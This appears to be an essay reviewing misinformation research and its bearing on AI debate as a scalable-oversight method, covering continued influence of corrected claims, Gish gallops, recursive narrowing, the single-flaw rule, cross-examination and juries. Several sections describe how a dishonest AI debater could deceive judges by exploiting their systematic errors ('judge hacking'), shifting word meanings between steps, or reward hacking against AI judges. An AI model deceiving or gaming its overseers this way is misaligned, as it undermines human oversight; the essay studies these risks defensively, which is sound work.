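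The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994). American psychology students read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. Early on, they read that a short circuit in a closet's wiring might have started the fire. Some students then read that someone had carelessly stored flammable materials in the closet, and later read a correction that the closet had been empty. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty.

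Both groups remembered the story about equally well. But the students who had read the withdrawn claim kept using it to explain what had happened, which is known as the continued influence effect. They might say that the fire was so intense because of the flammable materials, or that the insurer could refuse to pay because of negligence. The two groups differed by about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

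Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false*, repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers. Each of six questions about the fire had four possible answers, and participants divided ten points among them according to how plausible they found each. Those who had read the withdrawn claim gave 21.7 of their 60 points to the answers that relied on it, and the control group gave 15.8. An even split would have given those answers 15. So people still leaned towards the false explanation after the correction, though they gave most of their points to other answers. The difference between the groups was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half that in the original experiment, but this is a rough estimate because there were so few participants.

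Not every experiment has found that a false claim still influences people after it is corrected. Connor Desai and Reimers (2019), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions*, ran the story on the web, and in one experiment the people who had read the claim and its correction mentioned the flammable materials no more than people who had never read the claim. The correction may have worked completely, or the control group may have got the idea from the correction they read, which named the paint and gas cylinders. Laurent and colleagues suggest that participants may instead have paid more attention to the correction because they had to spend at least ten seconds on each message. If that is right, an attentive debate judge has some protection against false claims that have been corrected.

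### Why a corrected claim persists

Psychologists have two main explanations, with different implications for debate. According to the first, people remember both the claim and its correction, but the claim comes to mind automatically while recalling the correction takes effort. According to the second, people build a mental account of what happened and never fully revise it. Removing the paint and gas from the story leaves the fire without a good explanation, and people seem to prefer a complete account containing a falsehood to an accurate but incomplete one.

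If forgetting were the whole problem, debate would mostly solve it by letting the judge reread the transcript. Laurent and colleagues did not allow their participants to turn back. But if people remember the correction and still haven't fully revised their account to fit it, rereading may not help much.

Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tested these explanations on 435 people. Their story was about a town that shuts down its waterworks after a large number of fish die. One source blamed a company for dumping toxic chemicals, and another then said there was no evidence against the company. Each source was either a credible journalist or a blogger with little credibility. Some participants learned who each source was just before reading its statement, and others only afterwards.

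Participants who knew about the sources in advance believed the accusation more when it came from a journalist, and gave it up more readily when a journalist withdrew it. Credibility made no difference for those who learned about the sources afterwards, even though they did so well before the final questions. If the effect came only from what people recall when they answer, the late information should have mattered too. Hey and colleagues therefore favour the second explanation, although they grant that it can't explain all their results.

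This suggests a practical problem for an honest debater. Suppose Alice makes several claims, and Bob shows near the end that she has been unreliable throughout. The judge may not go back and reconsider what she said at the beginning. Bob would probably do better to challenge her reliability early. I would not lean on this too heavily—

it comes from a single story, and nobody asked the participants to reconsider the accusation, as Bob could ask the judge to do.

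The second explanation is otherwise fairly encouraging for debate. The correction in the warehouse story removed a cause without replacing it. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a review of ways to counter misinformation, recommends that a correction also supply an alternative explanation, such as what did cause the fire. An honest debater often does this anyway, because they are defending a rival answer. But Hey and colleagues note that an alternative explanation often weakens the effect without removing it. Some true answers also don't provide an alternative. If Alice says that a program contains a security flaw and Bob says that it doesn't, Bob can only deny the claim, like the correction in the warehouse story.

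The speed of a rebuttal may matter less than one would expect. In Johnson and Seifert's experiments, students who received the correction right after the false claim relied on the claim as much as students who received the correction later in the story. Debate can spare the judge a long delay, but a false claim may still influence the judge even when it is rebutted immediately.

A false claim may also survive correction only if it fits the rest of the story. *Did he or didn't he?* describes mixed evidence on whether withdrawn accusations continue to affect people's impressions of someone, and suggests that they may do so only when they cohere with what else people know about that person. Debate could make this problem worse, because a dishonest debater has an incentive to choose a falsehood that connects the whole case, whereas the fit of a false statement in a study depends on how the researcher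 happened to write it.

Warning the judge helps somewhat. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that people relied less on a withdrawn claim if they had first read a detailed explanation of the continued influence effect. Developers could give judges the same explanation before each debate with almost no effort.

### How much a correction achieves

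A correction can remove most of a false claim's influence without removing all of it. To measure a correction's effect, researchers need three groups: people who read only the false claim, people who read the claim and the correction, and people who read neither. The difference between the first two groups shows how much the correction did, and the difference between the last two shows how much of the claim's influence remains.

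Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants to estimate how much a false claim still influences people after it is corrected. Corrections didn't entirely eliminate the influence, but the average remaining effect was tiny. The correlation between having read the claim and what people believed after the correction was 0.05, which was barely statistically significant. The warehouse experiment therefore makes corrections look less effective than they usually are.

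Results also vary a good deal around the average. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had already encountered it several times, or when the correction was delayed. Debate avoids the delay, but a dishonest debater can still repeat a claim in every turn, so a rule against repetition might be worth having.

Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the falsehood. In a debate, that would mean Alice admitting she was wrong, which she has no incentive to do. Bob may be able to get some of the same effect by quoting her earlier statements against her.

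Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín reached a more pessimistic conclusion in a 2023 meta-analysis, finding that attempts to debunk misinformation about science were, on average, unsuccessful. In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) objected that this result came from pooling two different quantities. They were right that the result is easy to misread.

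Chan and Albarracín's measure counted the effect of the correction as positive and the remaining influence of the falsehood as negative. If people rate a claim 8 out of 10 after reading it, 5 after also reading the correction, and 2 if they have read neither, the correction has lowered belief by three points and three points of influence remain. The two cancel out, so a correction that removed half of the falsehood's influence would score zero, the same as "no debunking effect".

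Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defended the measure. They argued that debunking a claim means showing that it is false, not just reducing belief in it. They also said they had never claimed that corrections do nothing. They separately estimated the effect of corrections at 0.39 standard deviations, which means that the average person who read a correction believed the claim less than about 65% of the people who hadn't read one. That effect is much smaller than the 1.14 to 1.33 in an earlier meta-analysis by Chan and colleagues that wasn't limited to science.

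Even these separate estimates may be too high. Chan and Albarracin found signs that researchers who study corrections tend not to publish the ones that fail, while those who study persistence tend not to publish cases where little persisted. The first bias could make debate look more effective than it is, and the second could make it look less effective. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, argues that such averages shouldn't be taken at face value, partly because meta-analyses almost always include badly designed studies.

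For debate, the differences between kinds of claim are more useful than any overall average. In *How to unring the bell*, Walter and Murphy (2018) combined 65 studies and found a correlation of 0.35 between receiving a correction and believing the falsehood less. The correlation was 0.48 for claims that researchers had made up, but only 0.14 for misinformation already circulating in the real world and 0.15 for political misinformation.

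A false claim about an unfamiliar computer program is more like the made-up claims, because the judge has never heard it before and has no attachment to it. Bob's rebuttal has a good chance of correcting it. In a debate about immigration or vaccines, Alice can repeat falsehoods the judge has heard for years, so the lower figures are probably the better guide.

### Corrections rarely backfire

A correction could strengthen the false belief it is meant to correct. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that, after reading a correction, some conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. This became known as the backfire effect.

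The backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens belief in the false claim, doesn't seem to be common. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for it in five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, many of them politically divisive, and found no correction that backfired. Briony Swire-Thompson, Joseph DeGutis and David Lazer concluded in a 2020 review that backfire effects are not robust and that unreliable measurement may explain some of the reported cases.

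There is little evidence that Bob would make Alice's claim more believable by repeating it in order to rebut it, even though repetition makes statements seem truer. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* found only one clear demonstration of a correction backfiring in this way, in an unpublished manuscript about a flyer on flu vaccine myths. *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* describes later studies that failed to reproduce the backfire. Restating the claim may even help, since the same paper found that reminding people of misinformation improved their belief updating and their memory for corrections.

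Bob also doesn't need to worry much about how he orders his rebuttal, because what matters most is that the judge gets one at all. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* reports four experiments in which every format substantially reduced belief in the misinformation. In one of them, including a correction made about ten times as much difference as the choice of format.

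### Rebuttals in front of an audience

Most of these experiments involve a written correction from a neutral source. Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch came closer to a debate in 2019. They ran six experiments on public discussions in which one speaker denied scientific findings, such as those on vaccination. In some versions an advocate for science replied, and in others nobody did. The advocate could present the facts or expose the denier's rhetorical technique, for example by explaining that demanding a perfectly safe vaccine sets a standard no medicine could meet.

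Leaving the denier unanswered had the worst effect on the audience's attitudes and intentions. Both kinds of reply reduced the damage but didn't fully undo it, and using both together was no better than using one. Schmid and Betsch found no sign that replying backfired, even among groups they expected to be vulnerable, such as American conservatives. The study measured whether people wanted to be vaccinated, which isn't the same as deciding who was right, but a false claim would probably still have some effect on a debate judge after it was rebutted.

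Equal time can also mislead people about how much experts agree. In 2016 Derek Koehler showed people exactly how many experts in a survey were on each side of various economic issues. Some people also read a comment from one expert on each side. Although they still had the counts in front of them, these people saw less agreement among the experts than those who read no comments, and were worse at distinguishing the issues on which nearly all the experts agreed from those on which they were divided.

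Journalists call this false balance, and AI debate has it by design, because each answer gets one debater and the same number of words. Bob can tell the judge that almost every expert agrees with him, but that information didn't fully protect Koehler's participants. The problem is smaller for the questions debate is meant for, which may have no expert consensus to distort, but more serious if people use debate to settle questions that experts have already answered.

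Jurors are another close parallel, since they pay attention, take their task seriously and give a verdict soon after hearing the evidence. Trial judges sometimes tell them to disregard something they have heard. In 2006, Nancy Steblay and colleagues combined 48 studies of this, with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence influenced verdicts, and telling jurors to ignore it didn't necessarily remove that influence. Jurors complied better when the judge explained why the evidence was inadmissible.

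Whether jurors disregard evidence depends heavily on why they are told to. In a 1997 experiment by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers, mock jurors read about a recorded confession in a murder case. When the judge excluded the recording because it was barely audible, they largely ignored it. When he excluded it because the police had obtained it illegally, it still made them more likely to convict. An illegal recording may be accurate, so a juror who wants the right verdict has some reason to use it. A rebuttal in a debate is more like the first case, because Bob tells the judge that Alice's claim is false and explains why. The discouraging results about jurors therefore only partly apply to debate.

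### Twenty claims and five rebuttals

All of this concerns a false claim that does get a rebuttal. Equal time doesn't ensure that every claim gets one.

Suppose each debater has 600 words. Alice can state a false claim in 30 words, so she makes 20 of them. Bob needs 120 words to show that one claim is false, so if he spends all his words on rebuttal, he leaves 15 claims unanswered and has no room to argue for his own answer.

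Longer debates don't help. With 1,200 words each, Alice can make 40 claims and Bob can answer ten, so three quarters still go unanswered, which is now 30 claims instead of 15. The share Bob can answer depends on the ratio between the length of a claim and the length of its rebuttal. To answer all 20 of the original claims, he would need 2,400 words, four times Alice's 600. If Brandolini were right about the order of magnitude, and it applied to words, each rebuttal would take 300 words and Bob could answer only two claims in 600 words.

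The Gish gallop is the tactic of making more claims than an opponent has time to answer. People who debate creationists named it after Duane Gish, who was known for using it. Equal time removes the advantage a speaker would otherwise get from having the last word or a larger audience, but refuting a false claim still takes more effort than making one.

Whether Alice wins depends on how the judge treats the 15 unanswered claims. In some competitive debating, judges treat unanswered arguments as conceded, which would strongly favour Alice. A more sceptical judge would notice that all five claims Bob examined were false and conclude that the rest are probably no better. Under the single-flaw rule, Alice would lose, because a debater loses if even one of their claims is shown to be false.

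Bob has some options even without that rule. He can choose the five claims that matter most to Alice's case. If ten of her claims depend on the same bad study, he can discredit the study once. He can also expose a rhetorical technique she uses, since one explanation can cover every claim that relies on it. Schmid and Betsch found that exposing a technique helped about as much as presenting the facts. These options reduce the average time Bob needs per claim, but Alice can respond by choosing false claims that have nothing in common.

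### When AI writes the rebuttals

Brandolini complained about the human effort needed to refute false claims. AI has changed that part of the problem, because an AI system can write a detailed rebuttal tailored to the reader in seconds.

Thomas Costello, Pennycook and Rand showed in 2024 how well this can work. They asked 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their evidence. Each person then had a short written conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, an AI model from OpenAI, which tried to talk them out of it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and was still lower two months later. These were real beliefs, often strongly held, so the result is much better than one would expect from the meta-analyses.

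The reduction in false beliefs appears to have come from the facts the AI presented. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up in which the AI tried to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence, and the effect disappeared. This is encouraging for debate, where the honest side has more real evidence to draw on.

However, Costello and colleagues later tested the reverse with people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. They instructed GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to argue either for or against it. Both the ordinary model and a version without its usual safeguards raised belief about as effectively as they lowered it. A second conversation, in which the AI corrected what it had said, reversed the new beliefs. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to promote the theories.

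Nobody opposed the AI in these conversations, so they don't show what would happen if a judge heard both sides at once. They do show that AI gives Alice the same help as Bob. The successful second conversation is good evidence that a rebuttal can undo a recent falsehood if it has enough space. Writing faster doesn't create that space, because even if Bob can now produce 20 excellent rebuttals in a minute, each is still 120 words long and the judge still has to read them.

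Han, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Detection*, showed people transcripts of AI debates. In their system, ED2D, two teams of AI agents argue over whether a claim is true or false, using evidence from sources such as Wikipedia, and AI judges decide which team won. One group of participants saw the claim, the verdict and the full debate. A second group read a fact-check by the website Snopes, a third saw both the debate and the fact-check, and a fourth saw neither. Each group had 25 people, who judged ten true and ten false claims and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

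ED2D helped people when its verdict was right. They judged 80.4% of false claims correctly, compared with 63.6% for those who had no help and 85.6% for those who read Snopes. A separate group of participants saw claims that ED2D had got wrong. On the false ones, accuracy was 59.6% without help and 42.0% with ED2D, which is worse than random guessing. This happened even though the researchers had warned participants that explanations might come from AI and be unreliable.

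These people were misled even though they had read a debate in which one team argued for the correct answer and both teams had equal turns. But they had also seen the verdict, and Han and colleagues didn't test the transcript without it, so the verdict alone may have misled many of them. A judge in the 2018 proposal has no verdict to defer to. The claims were also ones on which AI judges had already found the wrong side more convincing, so it isn't surprising that people often agreed.

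People who saw both ED2D's mistaken explanation and the correct one from Snopes got 68.0% of the false claims right, compared with 81.2% for people who saw only the Snopes explanation. Adding the expert rebuttal therefore closed about two thirds of the accuracy gap between seeing only the mistaken explanation and seeing only the correct one. The pattern is much the same as in the warehouse experiment, where the correction removed most of the falsehood's influence but not all of it.

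### When the verdict comes at once

Corrections tend to wear off. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* links this to forgetting: as people forget that a headline was corrected, they start to believe it again. Corrections lasted longest when they showed the false and true headlines together, mainly because people were better at recognising later that they had seen a correction.

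This is a serious problem for a fact-checker, because the correction has to last until the next election or the next visit to the doctor. A debate judge, however, gives a verdict straight after reading the rebuttal, usually with the transcript still open. Training uses only that verdict, so it isn't affected if the judge later forgets the debate.

An immediate verdict protects the judge from forgetting the rebuttal, but it does little about the continued influence effect, which can occur when the judge never fully revises their account of what happened. The warehouse experiments found this effect even though participants answered questions soon after reading the story and many of them remembered the correction.

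The effect of a rebuttal could also fade between debates, because judges who assess many debates may meet the same falsehood repeatedly. A judge who rejects a claim may have forgotten the rebuttal by the time a different debater repeats the claim three weeks later, when it will seem familiar. Developers could reduce this risk by giving judges access to earlier rebuttals, or by limiting how many debates on one subject each judge assesses.

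Rani and colleagues asked 67 people to judge whether news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, people first judged some items alone, then discussed them with an AI chatbot and judged them again. The chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points. The researchers had removed the items that the chatbot got wrong, so the gain reflects advice that was nearly always right.

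At the end of each session, people judged new items without the chatbot. Their accuracy on these was 15.3 points lower in the fourth week than in the first session, almost entirely because they had become worse at spotting fakes. Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show whether they would have declined anyway. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before they had used the chatbot that day, fell by a smaller amount that could have been due to chance. Tiredness or short-term reliance on the chatbot may explain much of the larger drop at the end of sessions.

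The new items also mean that the study measured skill, not whether a correction had faded. A debate judge always has the debaters' help when giving a verdict, so losing the ability to work without it would do no immediate harm. The loss would matter when both debaters missed the same mistake, because only the judge could then notice it.

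## Does narrowing the dispute to one step protect the judge from bias?

A company has 1,024 invoices, and Alice claims they add up to £500,000. Bob correctly says the total is £490,000, but the judge only has time to look at one invoice. Longer speeches about the company's finances wouldn't help the judge decide which debater has added up the invoices correctly.

It would be better to make Alice divide her claim. She says that the first 512 invoices come to £260,000 and the other 512 to £240,000, and the judge checks that these figures add up to £500,000. At least one of them must be false, because two true figures would add up to the true total. Bob knows the real figures, so he names a half whose figure is false, and Alice has to divide that half into two groups of 256. After ten rounds only one invoice is left. Alice says it is for £10,400, Bob says it is for £400, and the judge looks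 at the invoice.

Alice can move the extra £10,000 from one half to the other, but she can't get rid of it. If her total had been true, she could have given true figures in every round, and Bob would have ended up disputing an invoice that supported her. This procedure is called recursive narrowing, and the claim about the last invoice is the final step. Narrowing a million invoices down to one would take only twenty rounds.

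Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below some enormous number. Alice says how many there are in total and how many are in the lower half of the range, and Bob says which half she got wrong. They keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime. The method also works for a long computer simulation. Alice gives the state at the end and at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this until they disagree about one step.

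Narrowing the dispute to one step might protect a judge from bias because a single step leaves little room for it. Someone who distrusts big companies, or has read several false stories about the company involved, can still read the figure on an invoice. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes the hope that judges can disprove a local claim as a proxy for disproving the global one.

### How far narrowing can go in theory

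Complexity theory sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. To apply it to debate, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a program can answer only fairly easy questions. If an AI system proposes answers for it to check, the program can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as a very large sudoku.

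Letting an opponent reply to the proposal further extends the range of problems debate can settle, and so does each additional turn. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, and both debaters play optimally, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needed an unreasonable amount of time. One example is working out who would win a perfectly played game of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

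Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve all such problems. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never gets the final step wrong.

The judge in such a debate has little to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how much of the evidence a judge has to inspect. They treat a question as a calculation by a circuit, a network of simple gates that each turn two bits (ones or zeros) into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. If her final answer is wrong, at least one of those outputs doesn't follow from its inputs, and Bob points to such a gate. The judge reads which gate Bob chose, the output Alice gave for it, and its two inputs.

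If the circuit has s gates, it takes log₂(s) bits to say which one Bob means. The output and the two inputs are three more bits, so the judge needs at most log₂(s) + 3. That is 13 bits for a circuit with 1,024 gates and 23 for one with about a million. Alice still has to write out a million values, but the judge ignores nearly all of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that a judge can't manage with much less. If the answer depends on all n input bits, the judge has to read at least log₂(n) bits.

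The judge's last check has a definite answer in a circuit, because everyone knows in advance what each gate should do, but judgments about arguments rarely have one. Reading so little is also risky, because a judge who reads only 23 bits and misreads one of them can reverse the result of a million-step calculation.

### One flaw is enough

Narrowing works only if the judge lets the final step decide the whole debate. Otherwise, a judge who discovers that Alice misreported one invoice might reason that she could still be right about the other 1,023. Irving and colleagues therefore want debates to follow the single-flaw rule, under which a debater loses if the opponent shows a flaw in any of the debater's arguments, however many there are.

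The rule changes the earlier example, in which Bob had 600 words and could refute only five of Alice's 20 false claims. Now he wins by refuting one of them in 120 words, which leaves him 480 words to argue for his own answer. Even a 300-word refutation, ten times as long as the claim, would fit within his limit. Alice's other 19 claims don't help her and give Bob more targets, so she would do better to make one carefully chosen claim.

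Narrowing the dispute therefore removes the reasons for several of the worries about equal time. The judge doesn't have to keep track of 20 claims at once. A debater gains nothing by making more arguments, and an unanswered claim doesn't count as a concession. Refuting a claim may still take more effort than making it, but Bob only has to do it once. If one refutation would be too long for the debate, he can narrow the dispute further until the remaining disagreement is small enough.

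The rule applies equally to honest debaters, who could lose over a careless remark. It is also awkward for arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence. Suppose Alice argues that a patient has a certain disease, partly because of a cough. Bob could correctly point out that plenty of people with coughs don't have the disease, but this doesn't show that Alice is wrong. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters say how confident they are in each point, so that Bob can attack the cough only if Alice has overstated its importance. They warn that people often find such arguments hard to judge, and that only experiments can show whether their suggestion would work.

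### Will people follow the rule?

Irving and colleagues suspect that human judges may find the single-flaw rule unintuitive. If Alice makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Bob shows the weaker one was misleading, the judge may be tempted to keep believing the convincing one.

This temptation has some rational basis, because catching Alice in a lie doesn't show that Bob's answer is right. Her lie may be irrelevant to her conclusion, and Bob may also be wrong. A sensible judge trying to pick the answer more likely to be true would treat the lie as one piece of evidence and would often still choose Alice's answer.

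But verdicts like that are poor for training debaters. If a debater can get away with lying about details, training won't discourage it. Debaters will also have little reason to divide their claims into parts that the judge can check, because each part gives the opponent something new to attack. In the invoice example, Alice could just repeat that the total is £500,000 and hope that the judge trusts her. The judge needs to penalise her for refusing to divide the total as well as for dividing it falsely.

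Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe experiments at OpenAI in 2019 that dealt with this by telling judges to assume that one debater was perfectly honest. On that assumption, catching Alice in a lie does show that Bob is the honest one, so it makes sense to rule for him. The judge can also accept anything both debaters agree on.

The assumption will sometimes be false, especially early in training, when both debaters may be making things up. Barnes and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect optimal play, because honesty is still the best strategy if it beats every dishonest one. They hadn't worked out how it would affect training.

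Judges may also find it hard to set aside what they believe. A judge who still finds Alice's vivid point convincing is much like the mock jurors who had to disregard an illegally recorded confession, since both must set aside something that seems true and relevant. Giving jurors a reason to ignore the confession helped, so developers should probably explain to judges why a single lie is enough.

If judges do follow the rule, the continued influence effect is much less of a problem. A false claim may still affect what the judge thinks about the question, but the judge no longer has to answer that question, only decide whether Bob refuted the claim. This seems to me the biggest advantage of narrowing over an ordinary debate with equal time.

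### Pinning a debater down

The OpenAI experiments also showed how hard it can be to reach a final step at all. Human debaters argued about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

At first the debaters wrote freely, and the debates didn't work reliably even when intelligent, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or ask a different one to regain control of the discussion. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered.

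Barnes and colleagues therefore made narrowing compulsory. In each round, each debater supported their position with two to four short claims and then objected to the other's. A debater could accept an objection or challenge it, and the next round was about one of the challenged objections. To make the test harder, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which one. The judge's verdict on the last round decided the whole debate.

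This created a new problem, because a short claim can become ambiguous out of context. In one debate about an iceberg with air inside it, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater used whichever meaning suited the step under attack. A judge looking at only one step could easily miss the switch.

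The researchers' solution was cross-examination. Bob can question a copy of Alice from just after she made her claim, before she knew which part he would attack. If the copy says "the iceberg" means only the ice, Bob attacks the conclusion that the water spills over. If it says the term includes the air, he attacks the claim about displacement. If different copies give different answers, he can show the judge the contradiction.

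Developers can copy an AI system in this way but not a person, so tests with people need substitutes, such as a teammate who leaves the room. Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination helped in practice. AISI lists repeating that result with human participants as an open task and notes that more recent human experiments haven't used cross-examination.

### How narrowing can magnify a bias

Narrowing the dispute to one step protects judges from belief bias only if it ends at a claim they have no opinion about. The argument about penguins and eggs has only one step, and belief bias still affects how people judge it.

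Irving and colleagues give an example from advanced mathematics in which the judge has no such opinion. Both debaters accept that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Alice then denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who has never heard of functors can still see that she is contradicting what she accepted. Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, because it isn't clear how well people can check statements full of words they don't understand.

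A dishonest critic could exploit even a judge who is nearly always right. Suppose a judge misjudges 2% of steps, and that mistakes on different steps are independent of each other. Alice's answer is true and depends on 100 true steps. Bob, a dishonest critic who knows the judge well, can look for a true step that the judge will call false. The probability that the judge would get all 100 steps right is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so there is about an 87% chance that Bob can find at least one to attack.

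This calculation assumes that Bob can recognise every mistake the judge would make, that he can steer the debate to any of the 100 steps, and that Alice can't change the judge's mind by explaining the step. If he could recognise only half of the mistakes, his chance would be 63%. The calculation also assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of each other. If they were all about statistics, for example, most arguments would contain none of them and a few would contain many.

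Still, if Bob has 100 steps to choose from, the judge can misjudge only about one step in 2,000 to keep Bob's chance below 5%. A dishonest Alice can use the same weakness by building an argument whose only false step is one the judge will accept.

A judge who weighed 100 separate pieces of evidence could get two of them wrong and usually still reach the right conclusion. Narrowing the dispute to one step removes this safety margin, because the conclusion then depends on a single piece. It also makes the findings of the misinformation experiments less reassuring. People still rejected about three quarters of repeated falsehoods on familiar topics, but a dishonest debater who could tell which quarter they would accept would use only those.

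The AISI post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* makes a similar point. Judges may be wrong about only a small fraction of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters might steer debates towards strange questions that fall mostly within that fraction. Testing judges on ordinary questions would then make them look much safer than they are. Developers can at least see which questions their trained debaters bring to judges, and could test judges on those if someone can find out the answers.

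### Would a jury help?

Judge hacking means winning by exploiting a predictable error of the judge. Voudouris, Witte and Akata examined it in a 2026 paper on recursive debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises their work as showing that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Carro and colleagues then tested juries of people and of AI models. Judge hacking has also occurred in practice, when AI systems were trained against an AI judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026).

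Juries look very effective if the jurors make different mistakes. If three jurors each misjudged 2% of steps independently and decided by majority vote, the majority would misjudge only about 0.12% of steps. Bob's chance of finding at least one such step among 100 would fall from 87% to 11%. With five jurors, that chance would be less than 1%.

A jury is much less useful if its members make the same mistakes. If half of each juror's mistakes were shared by every other juror, the whole jury would misjudge 1% of steps. Bob's chance would then be at least 63%, however many jurors there were. He would also have a strong reason to look for shared errors, because those would still win debates.

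Well-known falsehoods are likely to produce errors of this kind, since many jurors will have heard and believed the same ones. Choosing jurors with different backgrounds and knowledge may therefore matter more than choosing a lot of them. It is less clear whether jurors should talk to each other before voting, another question on AISI's research agenda. Discussion could help them correct each other's mistakes, but it could also let a persuasive juror spread a mistake to the rest.

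The AISI post instead suggests accepting only arguments that can survive some mistakes. Bob could overrule the judge's answers on a small fraction of questions, such as 2%, and Alice would win only if her argument held up whichever answers he changed. A serious problem, raised in a comment under the post, is that if Bob chooses after hearing the question, 2% of all possible questions could easily include every one that matters to Alice's argument.

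### Which questions can be narrowed?

An argument can survive mistakes only if it doesn't depend on every detail being right. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) designed a protocol around this idea in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. In their main example, an AI system defends an assumption in a research paper by claiming that most published papers on the subject support it.

Say there are 99 papers, and Alice claims that 66 of them support the assumption. If most papers don't support it, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of catching her. If they repeat the debate ten times with a new random choice each time, his chance of catching her at least once is about 94%.

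If Alice claims that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, one mistake among them makes her conclusion false. Bob might have to check all 50 to find that mistake. In Li and colleagues' protocol, he can instead win by showing that her argument is this sensitive to small errors. They think it reasonable to distrust any argument that depends on a long series of fuzzy human judgments all being right.

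They measure this sensitivity with a number called ρ (rho), which is 4 when Alice claims two thirds of the papers. Bob has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false claim at each level of the argument. If every claim divides into 99 smaller ones and the debate goes five levels deep, there are about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. Bob's chance of following false claims all the way down is still at least 1 in 4^5, or 1 in 1,024, so a few thousand debates would probably be enough to catch Alice. That is a lot, but Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better without more information about how people judge.

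Their proofs take the human's answers to the smallest questions as given, so they don't deal directly with biased judges. But some slack in an argument should help with biased judges too. If Alice needs 50 papers for a majority and has 66, she can leave out two that she knows the judge will wrongly reject. If she has only 50, she can't leave out any. AISI has called for experiments with people to find out whether small changes to a debate change the verdict.

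This requirement rules out many arguments. A long chain of reasoning is about as sensitive as an argument can be, because it fails if any link fails. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) had already used a similar requirement to deal with arguments containing errors that neither debater can feasibly locate.

Other questions are hard to narrow because the judge can't check the last piece of evidence, as they could with the invoice. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

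Narrowing the dispute to one step can also fail when chance is involved. Suppose Alice simulates the next ten years of an economy, with some random events each month. She could choose those events so that every month looks plausible but the ten years as a whole are extremely improbable. Bob may not be able to identify any one month as the mistake. He could sometimes expose her by finding a statistic that develops implausibly, but Irving and colleagues doubt that there will always be one.

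The most important difficulty may be that people often can't say how they combine different considerations. One debater can summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. This works well when the parts add up to a total, as invoices do. It is much less clear that it works for questions such as whether a policy is fair, where people may agree about every consideration and still disagree about how much each one matters.

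For questions that a debate can't settle, Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. For example, Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and Bob would then have to find an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska could offset. Developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless. But they might miss a confident answer to a question the debater should have declined, if the opponent couldn't convince the judge that nobody knew the answer.

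## What changes if both debaters play as well as possible?

In most misinformation research, neither the false claim nor the correction is as persuasive as it could be. People who spread rumours on Twitter may be careless or joking, and often nobody replies to them. In the warehouse experiments, the researchers wrote one false statement and one short correction, and had no reason to look for the most persuasive version of either. Training pushes AI debaters to look for the most persuasive version, and is meant to bring them close to optimal play, in which each debater uses the best strategy available against the other.

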